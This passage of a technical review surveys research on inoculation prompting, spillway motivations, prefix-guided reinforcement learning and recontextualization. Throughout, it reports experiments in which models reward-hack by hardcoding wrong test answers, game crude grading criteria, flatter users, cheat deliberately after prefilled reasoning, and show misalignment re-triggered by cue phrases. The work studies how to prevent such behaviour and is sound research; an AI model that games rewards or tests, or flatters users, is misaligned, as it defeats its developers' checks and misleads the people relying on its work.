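If inoculation works because the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, prompts that elicit more of the behaviour before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues measured elicitation and protection for every prompt they tried. The correlation between the two was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both the maths answers and the hacks by Mixtral, an instruction-following model. The pattern did not hold for Qwen-2-7B, which had no training in following instructions. None of the prompts made it hack before training, yet they protected it much better than unrelated prompts did. It may have learned to follow the prompt during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) suggests that bad behaviour can be hard to elicit even from instruction-trained models, since they may refuse.

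In an appendix, Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula for the effect:

change without the prompt = k × (level the training data reward − level the prompt already elicits)

Here k is the share of the training effect that carries over from the prompted model to the unprompted one. Suppose k is 1 and a trait scores 90 out of 100 in the data. Training under a neutral prompt that elicits the trait at 20 raises it by 70 points, while training under an inoculation prompt that elicits it at 80 raises it by only 10.

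The formula distinguishes two reasons a model may show little of a trait without the prompt. The model may have learned little (the gap was small), or it may have learned a lot that applies only under the prompt (k is small). The behaviour is tied to the aid only in the second case. In 32 measurements on GPT-4.1 mini, covering traits such as brevity, optimism and scepticism, k was consistently close to 1, though somewhat lower for large effects. The protection in that setting therefore came from the small gap.

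The same formula predicts that inoculating against an unwanted trait can also prevent the model from learning a wanted one. When the researchers trained a model on playful, empathetic answers and inoculated against playfulness, it also failed to learn empathy, because asking for playful answers had already made its answers more empathetic.

Prompting for the opposite of the trained behaviour should make the model learn that behaviour more strongly. For example, if a trainer asks for long answers but trains on short ones, the model should learn more brevity because the gap between the request and the training answers is large. Researchers who call this window shifting tested it on GPT-4.1 with sets of 500 examples and prompts asking for answers of various lengths. When the training answers were a quarter of the length the prompt would normally elicit, the trained model's answers to the test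 prompts were on average about half as long as before.

But when the test prompt asked for short answers, window shifting did not produce shorter ones than ordinary training. The best window-shifted model cut answer length by 19.0%, compared with 20.1% for a model trained with no added prompt. Training against the prompt also taught the model to ignore requests about length. The spread of its answer lengths across test prompts, relative to the mean, fell from 0.81 to as low as 0.29. In a second test, on reward hacking, all the training prompts gave similar results.

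### From fixed data to reinforcement learning

Both October papers used fixed training data. Alex Mallen, who co-wrote the paper by Wichers and colleagues, has argued that inoculation should also work in on-policy reinforcement learning and with vaguer prompts.

Mallen hypothesises that rewarding a prompted hack in on-policy learning should strengthen the connection between the prompt and the hack, so that removing the prompt removes the behaviour. This still needs experiments. In on-policy learning, the model writes its own responses with the prompt in its context, so if an otherwise well-behaved model hacks when instructed to, the prompt is probably the reason. With fixed data, the responses come from elsewhere, and the prompt may not explain all the misbehaviour in them. If a training response insults the user but the prompt only contains an instruction to hack the tests, the model may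 learn to be insulting in general. The argument does not apply to recontextualization, where the trainer adds the prompt only after sampling.

A toy model, not taken from any of these papers, helps show what the argument depends on. Suppose the behaviour has probability p, and its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are the sum of a general term that always applies and a prompt term that applies only when the prompt is present. If the behaviour has probability 1% without the prompt and 90% with it, the general term is −4.6 and the prompt term is +6.8.

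Training on one fixed demonstration raises log p, where p is the probability that the model produces the behaviour, and the gradient on the general term is 1 − p. In on-policy learning, the model has to produce the behaviour before training can reinforce it. If the behaviour earns reward 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected gradient per attempt is p(1 − p).

| | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
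|---|---|---|
| Probability of the behaviour | 1% | 90% |
| Push on the general term from one demonstration | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Expected push per on-policy attempt | 0.0099 | 0.09 |

With fixed data, the prompt reduces the push on the general term to a tenth. In on-policy learning, the prompt makes that push nine times larger, because without it the model almost never hacks and training has almost no hacking to reinforce. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but with groups of eight the push is still about eight times larger with the prompt. The protection seen with fixed data can therefore reverse early in reinforcement learning.

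The reversal does not last if training continues. Taking the prompted model from 90% to 99% raises the log-odds by 2.4. If the two terms share the rise equally, the general term gains 1.2 and the behaviour ends up at 3.2% without the prompt. Training a model to 99% without the prompt puts the whole rise into the general term, so the model shows the behaviour in 99% of unprompted attempts. In this toy model, the run without the prompt falls behind at first and overtakes once both runs show the behaviour in about 4% of unprompted attempts, so the early reversal is small in absolute terms. It matters most when the prompt introduces a hack that the model would never have found by itself.

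Mallen in effect argues that the two terms share the rise unequally. In a model this simple, an update credits every active feature in proportion to its strength, whether or not it caused the response. If the prompt's internal signal is three times as strong as the general one, nine-tenths of the rise goes through the prompt, and the unprompted rate ends at 1.3% instead of 3.2%. How a large network divides the credit is an empirical question.

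### The spillway experiments

Some of the most useful evidence comes from the post *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026). A spillway motivation, named after the channel that lets water over a dam safely, is a harmless desire for a high score that developers deliberately give a model alongside its wish to do what users intend. During training, the developers tell the model that it is "unsatiated", meaning that its score depends on its work and it may hack to get a good one. When the model is in use, they tell it that its score will be 1 whatever it does. This should satisfy the desire, so that only the good motives guide its actions.

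The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 93 hard programming problems. Each problem had a test with a wrong expected answer, so correct programs received no reward. The prompt showed all the tests, and the model could get full reward by hardcoding the expected answers.

Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model in two stages. The first was synthetic document fine-tuning, which means training a model on invented documents to give it knowledge or a belief. The documents, about five million tokens in total, described PRISM-4, a fictional AI with a spillway motivation. The second stage was a supervised warm start on 200 examples in which an unsatiated PRISM-4 thinks about its score and decides to hack. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies with inoculation prompts and neither of these stages.

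| Method | Hacking at test time |
|---|---|
| Spillway with the warm start | About 10% |
| Spillway without the warm start | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that names the hack | About 0% |

The general prompts ask the model to hack without explaining how to do it in this environment. One of them, called "please hack", says that hacks will help the developers find weak spots. A prompt with the same name in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) asks the model to "reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and describes this as helpful, aligned behaviour.

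The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Only the spillway models had extra training beforehand, and their warm start used the same hack that reinforcement learning later rewarded. A developer who already knew the hack could probably detect and penalize it.

The researchers suggest that how much a model hacks at test time depends largely on how much hacking it still has to learn during reinforcement learning. After the warm start, the model hacked about 40% of the time when unsatiated and almost never when satiated, so it had already done much of the learning. The hacking rate at the start was also much higher with the prompt that names the hack than with the general prompts.

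The toy model gives figures close to the observed 10% and 0%. If a model starts at 40% with the training prompt and 1% without it, and training raises the 40% to 99%, it ends at about 11% without the prompt when the two terms share the rise equally. If it starts at 90% with the prompt instead, it ends at about 3% without it. However, the equal split, the 1% and the 99% are all assumptions.

The toy model fails on the run without a warm start. An equal split would give 50% at test time even if the training prompt had no effect at first, but the observed figure was about 100%. Nearly all the learning must have gone into something the training and test prompts had in common. That is plausible if the two prompts differed only in their text about the score and the model had never been trained to act on that difference. The researchers also show six runs out of 95 that do not fit their explanation.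 In some, the model learned a lot of hacking in training and showed none at test time, and in others the opposite happened.

The 50% result is disappointing for Mallen's argument, because the model explored under a prompt that asked for hacks and half of the hacking remained after the prompt was removed. Results from other experiments vary widely. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of training attempts under a one-line hint, but almost never did so after the hint was removed. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models inoculated during reinforcement learning on programming tasks still hacked 23–45% of the time, depending on the system prompt used to test them.

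*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes the protection in reinforcement learning as partial. It also notes that Anthropic used the technique when training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to the company's risk reports.

### Would any fixed prompt do the same?

Two of Tan's co-authors, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, raise the main objection to this line of evidence. They argue that training with any fixed prompt can make everything the model learns from the examples depend on that prompt, an effect they call conditionalization. An inoculation experiment removes the prompt before testing, so it would find less of the unwanted trait even if the prompt were unrelated to that trait. In the earlier formula, k would be small for every trait.

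They checked this by replicating and extending seven setups from the two October papers, mostly on small Qwen models. Besides the inoculation prompts, they trained with irrelevant sentences such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", and with thousands of rewordings of each inoculation prompt. Rewording should break any link to one fixed sentence while leaving the request intact.

Irrelevant sentences suppressed at least some traits in five of the seven setups. In the Spanish and capitals setup they made the traits generalize better, and the replication of the programming experiment was inconclusive. Inoculation prompts reduced the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one in six setups. For example, when Riché and Warncke trained on playful answers in French and inoculated against playfulness, the model lost most of its French too. Rewording the prompt restored most of the French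 but only a little of the playfulness, but in most of the other setups it also brought back much of the unwanted trait.

Even ordinary prompts that aren't intended as inoculation can mislead in this way. A Qwen model trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt showed clearly less emergent misalignment when tested under "You are a helpful assistant" than a model trained and tested under the same prompt.

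Riché and Warncke also warn about prompts that ask for exactly what the data contain. Such a prompt leaves the model nothing to learn from the data. This is a third way to get a low score at test time, but it also prevents the model from picking up any skill that someone wants it to learn from the same data.

They conclude that conditionalization explains part of the reported effect, that how much it explains varies a lot between setups, and that inoculation at its best mainly works as intended. That seems fair, because the placebo prompts in Tan and colleagues and the unrelated prompts in Wichers and colleagues did much worse than the real ones, which conditionalization alone cannot explain. But the experiments behind this conclusion used weak models, with one training run per data point, and could not show how much of any particular result was real.

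Conditionalization can also be harmful. Alex Cloud trained a model to misbehave only when an inoculation prompt was present. The model behaved well without the prompt, but with the prompt it was more broadly misaligned than a model trained on the same bad data with no prompt. A random string in place of the prompt had about the same effect. One interpretation is that the model had developed two characters, and the one that appeared with the prompt had been trained only on bad behaviour.

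Behaviour that stays tied to the aid is a problem for trainers who use aids to teach something good. If the hint or instruction is fixed, the model can come to depend on it for the skill as well as for everything else in the response. This may be part of why Qwen3-4B did worse than with plain GRPO when Lu and colleagues left their instructions in the training context. Rewording the aid from one example to the next is an easy precaution.

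### Cues that bring the behaviour back

If the behaviour is only tied to the prompt, a similar prompt should bring it back. Tan and colleagues noticed this in their first experiments. They had inoculated a model against emergent misalignment from insecure code, and the system prompt "You write secure code" made it misaligned again.

*Conditional misalignment* studies such cues and reports that sentences similar in form to the inoculation prompt bring back broad misbehaviour, even when they mean the opposite of the prompt. Written reasoning and training on the model's own responses each weaken the effect, but neither removes it. Reinforcement learning usually involves both, so the effect is probably weaker there than in these experiments.

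The same work shows that cues form without an inoculation prompt. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip. They trained another copy on ordinary conversations with 20% insecure code mixed in. Under 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings.

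In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on bad medical, financial, legal, security and sports advice with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt restored. Part of the higher rate may be simple obedience to the prompt, since in a separate experiment the same sentence made an untrained model misbehave 39.7% of the time.

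Kwon and colleagues then tried many other prompts and tested whether similarity to the training prompt predicted which ones would bring the behaviour back. They measured similarity between the prompts' texts, using a standard text-comparison model, and between the trained model's activations just before it began to answer. For misalignment in the smaller model, the rank correlation with the behaviour was 0.67 for text similarity and 0.89 for activation similarity. In a version of the capital-letters test, text similarity was no help (−0.24), while activation similarity reached 0.90.

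This could explain why "You write secure code" works as a trigger, since a sentence with the opposite meaning can still put the model in much the same internal state. It also means a developer cannot list the dangerous cues by looking for paraphrases. However, the evidence is correlational, because Kwon and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the behaviour followed.

An irrelevant training prompt may leave behind a worse trigger than an explicit instruction to be evil, because people don't expect an innocent remark to cause bad behaviour. Another experimenter trained a model on harmful data with the prompt "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all". Four sentences that were not in the training data then triggered the misbehaviour just as strongly, although they had no effect on a model without this training.

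One remedy is to show the model when the behaviour should not appear. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) points out that if every training answer is in French and in capitals, the model cannot learn from the data which of the two habits should depend on the prompt. Its method keeps the inoculation prompt on the flawed examples and adds a small number of clean examples under prompts that do not ask for the flaw. Across five setups, the paper reports that a narrower range of prompts triggered the flaw, and that the model retained the wanted trait better, than when every example had the same inoculation prompt. The drawback is that someone has to find or write the clean examples.

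### How exactly the prompt must describe the behaviour

The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is short, yet it describes what goes wrong in three different datasets. One of the technique's inventors later tried similar prompts on more realistic reward hacks, in which the program looks sound and the reasoning plausible. A simple request to hack whenever possible made little difference to the misalignment that followed. An adapted version of the long instructions used to generate the data, including a sample hack, eventually removed it. A short request may not specify which features of a subtle response it is meant to account for.

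Small changes in wording can matter too. In the maths experiment by Wichers and colleagues, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected the model against agreeing with wrong answers much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". They also saw signs that protection weakens with longer training on the Reddit and programming data, perhaps because training overrides the model's initial understanding of the prompt.

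If Mallen's argument is right, prompts can be vaguer in reinforcement learning, where the model's own reading of the prompt produces the hack. But in the spillway experiments, naming the hack cut test-time hacking from about 50% to about 0%, which suggests that precise prompts help in reinforcement learning too. Relying on precision is a practical problem, because a developer who can describe the hack that precisely can often filter it out instead.

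There is a different limit with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) revisits a maths test by Wichers and colleagues in which a user proposes a wrong greatest common divisor. The new version is designed to prevent shortcuts. The researchers tried 16 inoculation prompts in each of two positions. When the prompt came after the user's message, agreement with the wrong answer fell by an average of 20.9 percentage points, and by up to 55.3 points for individual prompts.

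Wichers and colleagues measured how often the model confirms a wrong answer, and by that measure this result would count as a success. But the models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition. Instead, they refused the task, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's number. The prompt had reduced the habit of agreeing, but the training data contained no examples of correcting a user, so the models had not learned to do that instead.

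## The view that reward, not the aid, settles what is learned

The models in the sycophancy experiment could learn only from the responses in their training data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and may find a better strategy than the one the aid encourages. If reward determines what is learned, the aid matters mainly at the start, and reward then reinforces whichever responses succeed most often.

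The case for this view is strongest when the aid is a masked prefill. Suppose a prefix mentions a theorem and the model continues it eight times. Six continuations apply the theorem, and one of them reaches the right answer. The other two drop the theorem, and both are right. The mean reward is 3/8, so each success has an advantage of +0.625 and each failure −0.375, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The advantages sum to −1.25 for the six continuations that use the theorem and +1.25 for the two that don't, so training moves the model away from the strategy in the prefix. Masking keeps the prefix's tokens out of the update, so they don't offset this.

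If all eight continuations had used the theorem, there would have been no alternative to strengthen.

### PrefixRL, step by step

Setlur and colleagues call their method PrefixRL. In their main experiment, they chose 1,000 hard maths problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had failed in all of 512 attempts. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Sample from the same model until it has produced one correct solution, or trace, for each problem.
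2. Cut each trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and keep the part before each cut as a prefix.
3. Append each prefix to its problem. This gives 3,000 prefixed problems, which join the 1,000 plain ones in training.
4. Let the model write eight responses to each problem, and reward those that reach the right final answer.
5. Update the model on the tokens it has just written, and mask the prefix.

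*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) explains that without the mask, the prefix tokens would share the advantage of the continuation that followed them. The model would then get credit or blame for steps it didn't take. The paper also uses masked prefixes for coding agents, where a prefix is a series of saved actions that the trainer has to rerun to restore the files and tool outputs.

Training on a teacher's prefixes sometimes works better than masking them. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) tested agents on simulated household tasks, such as cleaning an object and putting it away. Average success was 52.6% when the prefixes served only as context and 70.3% when the model also trained on them. But training on the prefixes teaches the model the teacher's moves directly, so reward for the model's own continuations no longer accounts for everything it learns.

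The main alternative to PrefixRL was supervised training on the traces followed by reinforcement learning. Even counting the computing used to find the traces, PrefixRL needed about half as much computing as this method to reach the same accuracy on the plain training problems, and it finished about 45 percentage points higher. Accuracy also improved on problems outside the training set. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, first-try accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%, 12 points above the strongest alternative.

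### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Adding prefixed problems changes the objective that training maximizes, even though the goal is only to solve the plain ones. Setlur and colleagues prove that this change is harmless if every trace is correct and some policy that the model could in principle represent always writes exactly those traces.

Let J(π) be the expected number of plain problems that a policy π solves, and P(π) the expected number of prefixed problems it solves. PrefixRL maximizes

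P(π) + J(π)

and the theorem states that any policy that maximizes this sum also maximizes J(π) alone.

The proof for 3,000 prefixed and 1,000 plain problems starts with the policy that writes out the traces. It scores 4,000, since it solves every plain problem and completes every prefix correctly. Any policy that maximizes the sum must also score 4,000. At most 3,000 of that can come from the prefixed problems, so the policy must solve all 1,000 plain ones. Without the two assumptions, a perfect score might be impossible, and the best policy might fail some plain problems to do better on prefixed ones.

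The theorem concerns policies at the maximum, and there can be many. A policy that solves everything scores 4,000 whether it always or never uses the strategy in the prefix. The theorem doesn't determine which of these policies training will reach, or whether it will reach any.

Which policy the model learns to use can matter a great deal outside training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes an experiment without prefixes, using a model that contained two policies, called Alice and Bob, and two datasets with the same underlying questions. Reinforcement learning on Bob's dataset led the model to act as Bob almost all the time. Its accuracy rose on that dataset and fell to 0% on Alice's. The paper attributes the fall to the choice of policy rather than to a loss of the ability to answer.

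Setlur and colleagues also construct a task in which a prefix greatly raises the chance of success. The model must guess a hidden string of binary digits and earns reward only if the whole string is right. With 30 digits, a random guess succeeds about once in a billion attempts, but half the time if the model is given the first 29. Once the model has learned the last digit, it can learn the one before it, and so on back to the start, much as Salimans and Chen's agent did in Montezuma's Revenge.

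This construction supports the idea that an aid works by helping the model find reward. But only one string earns reward, so the trained model reproduces the demonstration exactly. Reward can move the model away from the behavior the aid produced only when more than one behavior earns reward.

### Improvement without the prefix

The theorem depends on including plain problems in the training mixture. Without them, a policy can solve all 3,000 prefixed problems and none of the plain ones, and still be at the maximum. Setlur and colleagues found that, in practice, models trained only on problems with a prefix also improve on problems without one, an effect they call back-generalization.

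In one experiment, a model trained on solution prefixes within a fixed range of lengths was tested at every length, including zero. Accuracy rose first near the trained lengths, then on shorter prefixes, and eventually on problems with no prefix. When all the training prefixes were very long, transfer was slower, but the model had still improved on problems with no prefix after 800 steps. When the very long prefixes came from a different model family, there was little transfer even by then. A very long prefix leaves the model only the last part of the solution to write, so training has less influence on the choices it must make at the beginning when there is no prefix.

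*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) provides further evidence. Its method adjusts the prefix length throughout training so that the model succeeds about half the time, the rate at which rewards within a group vary most. It then phases the prefixes out over the last fifth of training. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way solved 48.2% of held-out problems on the first try, compared with 30.1% after plain GRPO.

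Without the forced phase-out, the figure was 44.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on it. However, this is not a clear case of back-generalization, because the method shortens the prefixes anyway as the model improves, and the easiest fifth of the problems had no prefixes left by the middle of training.

### When the learned strategy departs from the prefix

Setlur and colleagues tested whether the model uses the strategy suggested by the prefix when it gets a problem without one. They trained the model separately on each of two hard problems, using only prefixes of a single correct trace, and searched its responses for keywords that indicate a strategy.

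For one problem, more than half of the prefixed versions mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which determines whether a network can have a given list of connection counts. At the start of training, the model used the theorem in close to 90% of its continuations. That share fell steadily, although the prefixes stayed the same. An approach that the researchers identified by the words "Dirichlet Theorem" rose from under 2%. Both changes also appeared when the model answered the problem without a prefix, a version that was not in the training data.

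This is the most direct evidence that a model can abandon a strategy the aid gave it. The prefixes came from a trace that ended in the right answer, so the model wasn't just recovering from a failed attempt. Setlur and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards exposed the flaws in a weaker strategy sooner.

That explanation is plausible but untested, because the evidence is how often each keyword appeared, not how often the responses containing it were right. Keywords are also a rough measure of which strategy a response uses, since a response can name a theorem and then drop it, or use the idea without naming it. Because the fall was gradual, a shorter run would have left a model that still favoured the strategy in the prefix.

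### POPE and the joining account

In *POPE* (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) use a similar method and offer an explanation for why training with a prefix helps the model when the prefix is absent. They look for the shortest opening of a human-written solution that lets the model succeed at least once. They put this opening in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops, and train on equal numbers of guided and unguided problems. The opening is a hint in form because it is in the prompt, but it works much like a prefill.

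They tested POPE on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using problems the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. After training with POPE, it solved 15.5% of the plain versions on the first try, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Given sixteen tries, it solved 42.5%, compared with 32.9%. When they added about 1,000 easy problems to the training mixture, POPE reached 14.0% on the hard problems and ordinary training reached only 2.2%, because ordinary training mostly improved the model on problems it could already solve.

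Qu and colleagues explain the transfer by what they call stitching, in which the model joins its own opening moves to continuations it learned with the hint. To solve a plain problem, the model has to reach a promising intermediate point and then finish from there:

P(success) = P(reaching a promising point) × P(finishing from it)

For example, a model might reach such a point in 2% of its attempts and finish from it 5% of the time, for a success rate of 0.1%. If guided training raises that 5% to 80%, the success rate on plain problems becomes 1.6%. About 12% of groups of eight attempts then contain a success, up from 0.8%. Reinforcement learning on the plain problems can then strengthen the opening moves that led to these successes.

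The model's habit of going back over earlier steps should make joining easier, because a model that restates or rederives part of the hint passes through reasoning it might also reach alone. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier draft of the paper, notes that training reinforces these restatements when the response succeeds. So even if the trainer never trains on the hint itself, the hint's ideas can enter the update in the model's own words. The effect of any one restatement may be small, since a model that can see a text is already likely to repeat it.

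To test the joining account, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the hint. The model then solved more problems with the hint and fewer without it. This result fits the account, though the model may also have learned from the ban to rely on the hint.

They also compared the models' unaided solutions to one inequality problem. The hint was to look for a bound by constructing an extreme case. The model trained with the usual instruction also explored extreme cases, though it didn't use the hint's particular construction. The model trained with the ban instead began by setting all the values equal. Both models had trained with the same hints and the same reward, so the difference came from how they were told to use the hint. If that result holds beyond one problem, reward alone doesn't settle which strategy a model learns.

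### Evidence for shared internal representations

The joining account can explain only a limited gain when training includes no plain problems. If guided training improved only the finish and left the model's openings unchanged, the success rate on plain problems could not exceed the rate at which the untrained model reaches a promising point, which is 2% in the example above.

Setlur and colleagues found that the openings do change. In the keyword experiment, they examined the early part of the model's responses to the plain problem, corresponding to what the prefix had covered in training. Strategies became more or less common in these openings as they did in the prefixed responses. In the second of the two problems, this happened even though over 90% of the prefixes lacked the keyword. Their explanation is that the model represents the prefixed and plain versions similarly, so an update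 on one changes its behaviour on the other.

They tested this further with pairs of problems. In one problem, a league has 16 eastern and 14 western teams, and each team has played every other team in its own division once. The task is to find the smallest number of games at which all teams can be level if only games between divisions are added. An eastern team that finishes with k games needs k − 15 more, and a western team needs k − 13. Each added game involves one team from each division, so 16(k − 15) = 14(k − 13), which gives k = 29. The other problem is to determine when 300 people can form new friendships so that everyone has the same number of friends. In both problems, every member of a network must end up with the same number of connections.

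The researchers trained the model on the league problem with the friendship problem and its solution in the prompt, then tested it on each problem alone. These are its chances of solving each one at least once in four tries:

| Training | League problem | Friendship problem |
|---|---|---|
| League problem with the friendship problem and its solution in the prompt | 63% | 60% |
| League problem alone | 18% | Limited improvement |

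If the four tries are independent, the first column corresponds to success rates of about 22% and 5% per attempt. Putting an unrelated problem in the prompt worked no better than training directly on the target problem.

The 60% is striking because the model had never trained on answers to the friendship problem, although it had seen a solution many times. It does not seem to have memorized that solution, since the probability it gave to the solution's text barely changed and it reached the answer in different words.

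Even so, the experiment involved one related pair of problems, and Setlur and colleagues describe their account of internal representations as speculation. They inferred shared representations from the responses and their probabilities, without examining activations. Their account also overlaps with POPE's, because Qu and colleagues argue that many different texts can lead to similar internal states. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the openings change before the model has had any success on the plain problem. The keyword results suggest that they do, so joining is probably only part of the explanation.

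### Habits and motives

A reward that covers only the final answer leaves much of the model's behaviour undetermined. Beliaev compared two other prefix methods on held-out problems. The model trained with fixed prefix lengths solved 36.2% and wrote about 8,000 tokens per response. The model trained with prefixes that shrank to nothing on a set schedule solved 36.8% and wrote about 5,400. Both runs rewarded correct answers, so the difference in length probably came from how the methods used the aid. The 5,400 figure is from a single run.

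Reward is even less able to determine a model's motives. A weak mathematical strategy leads to more wrong answers, so training can remove it, but a bad motive that leads to the same programs as a good one earns the same reward. The Erdős–Gallai result therefore doesn't show that reward would remove a motive that an aid had introduced.

A direct test would prefill the model's reasoning with a stated motive, reward its continuations, and then examine its behaviour without the prefill. Studies that do this are hard to find. In the nearest one, the research group EleutherAI prefilled the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with thoughts about exploiting flaws in the grading of programming problems. The group did this to estimate how likely the model was to cheat, and did not train it on the continuations.

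Their results suggest that such an experiment would need carefully chosen prefills. Early in training, GPT-OSS-20b cheated in 18.6% of attempts when given the first 100 words of reasoning from a specially trained copy of itself, but in only 0.9% when given reasoning that Claude had written to lead to the exploit. A stated intention to cheat can therefore fail to produce cheating, which would leave the trainer with little to reward.

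EleutherAI also found that early cheating often looked accidental. At one early stage of training, 62.5% of the 56 successful exploits had reasoning with no mention of exploiting anything. At a later stage, this was true of only 16.7% of 192. The model was trained on examples of exploits, not with reinforcement learning, where accidental cheating might not come first. If it does, a prefill that announces an intention to cheat would make the model cheat deliberately at a stage when most of its cheating would otherwise be accidental, and reward would strengthen deliberate cheating from the start.

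## When the prompt used for sampling differs from the prompt used for training

A trainer can also replace the aid with a different prompt before the update, even one that asks for the opposite behaviour. This helps distinguish between two of the views. The prompt used for sampling should matter most if training strengthens whatever disposition produced a response, but the prompt used for training should matter most if behaviour becomes tied to the conditions of the update.

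In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2026), Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues call the general technique recontextualization. ("Specification gaming" is another name for reward hacking.) The model writes a response under one prompt, a scorer rates it as usual, and training updates the model as if it had written the response under a different prompt. Context distillation is the special case in which the second prompt is the first with an instruction removed.

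Azarbal and colleagues try to prevent hacking by making the training prompt more permissive than the sampling prompt. For example, they might sample an answer with an instruction to be honest, then train the model on that answer with an instruction to lie. An honest answer then teaches the model to be honest even when told to lie, while a dishonest one teaches it only that it may lie when asked to.

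A developer who suspects a flaw in the reward could try to fix the reward instead, but that can be hard. For example, human raters tend to favour flattery, and there is no obvious way to collect ratings without that bias.

### Nine combinations

Suppose a flawed reward favours a hack, and the sampling prompt and training prompt can each discourage the hack, stay neutral or encourage it. The table shows how much hacking to expect under a neutral prompt after training, both if only the sampling prompt matters and if only the training prompt matters. If the reward alone determines what the model learns, hacking should rise in every row. The last column gives the results of an experiment on gaming evaluation criteria, compared with the model before training unless otherwise noted.

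| Sampling prompt | Training prompt | If the sampling prompt decides | If the training prompt decides | Hacking found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging | Discouraging | Little | Most | Rise |
| Discouraging | Neutral | Little | Some | Less than after ordinary training |
| Discouraging | Encouraging | Little | Little | Fall |
| Neutral | Discouraging | Some | Most | Rise, more than after ordinary training |
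| Neutral | Neutral (ordinary training) | Some | Some | Rise |
| Neutral | Encouraging | Some | Little | Fall |
| Encouraging | Discouraging | Most | Most | Rise of at least 1.3 points |
| Encouraging | Neutral | Most | Some | Rise of at least 1.3 points |
| Encouraging | Encouraging | Most | Little | Rise |

In this experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini on tasks with crude criteria for judging the answer, such as its length or the presence of certain keywords. For each task, the model wrote 50 responses, a language model picked the one that best met the criterion, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the picks. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning that imitates only the best-scoring responses. A judge then scored the trained models' hacking from 0 to 10. When the sampling prompt discouraged hacking and the training prompt encouraged it, the score fell by 0.34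 points, while answer quality stayed at about 9.2 out of 10.

Neither the sampling prompt nor the training prompt decides the outcome alone, since hacking rose both when the two prompts discouraged it and when they encouraged it. Wichers and colleagues' explanation of inoculation on fixed data fits better. They argue that a model has less of a behaviour to learn when the prompt already elicits it. On this account, the outcome depends on the gap between the level of a trait in the training responses and the level the training prompt already elicits.

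Suppose a model hacks in 5%, 20% and 60% of responses under the discouraging, neutral and encouraging prompts, and that picking the best-scoring responses raises these shares to 15%, 40% and 85%. The effect of training depends on the gap between the share of hacking in the responses picked under the sampling prompt and the model's original share under the training prompt. Using the same prompt for both gives gaps of +10, +20 and +25 points, so hacking rises each time. Sampling under the discouraging prompt and training under the encouraging one gives 15 − 60 = −45 points, so hacking falls, while the reverse gives 85 − 5 = +80 points. These figures are invented, but they follow the table's pattern of rises and falls.

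The same arithmetic favours sampling with the aid and training without it when the trainer wants the aided behaviour to last. Lu and colleagues got their best scores with this combination, which also unintentionally produced a reward-hacking model in the perfect-labels experiment.

The meaning of the training prompt also mattered. When the sampling prompt was neutral, training with a general request to overfit to the criteria reduced hacking more than training with a request that named each task's specific cheat. Irrelevant training prompts did not help in this setting. Azarbal reports that they did work in a couple of other settings, similar to what Riché and Warncke found in *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*.

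### Incorrect tests and flattery

The coding experiment also used GPT-4.1-mini and selected the best-scoring responses. The model saw three tests for each problem, the first of which was wrong, and the reward was the number of tests passed. After ordinary training, the model hacked in up to about 33% of its answers to a neutral prompt. The best result came from sampling with an instruction never to hard-code test cases, then training with an instruction to do anything to pass them. That model hacked about 11% of the time and wrote correct programs more than 53% of the time.

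Recontextualization helped even when the researchers sampled only one response per problem and did no selection. That version doesn't use reward, so the improvement must come from the mismatch between the sampling and training prompts.

For sycophancy, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B-Base a little supervised training, then ran three rounds of sampling, selection and fine-tuning with a reward for both quality and flattery. They tested the resulting models under the plain system prompt "You are an AI assistant." On their measure of the true goal, recontextualized models scored about 16.5 and ordinarily trained ones about 15.5. The best combination was a sampling prompt that discouraged flattery and the plain prompt for training. It matched ordinary training on answer quality and produced less flattery.

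### Does the encouraging prompt bring the hacking back?

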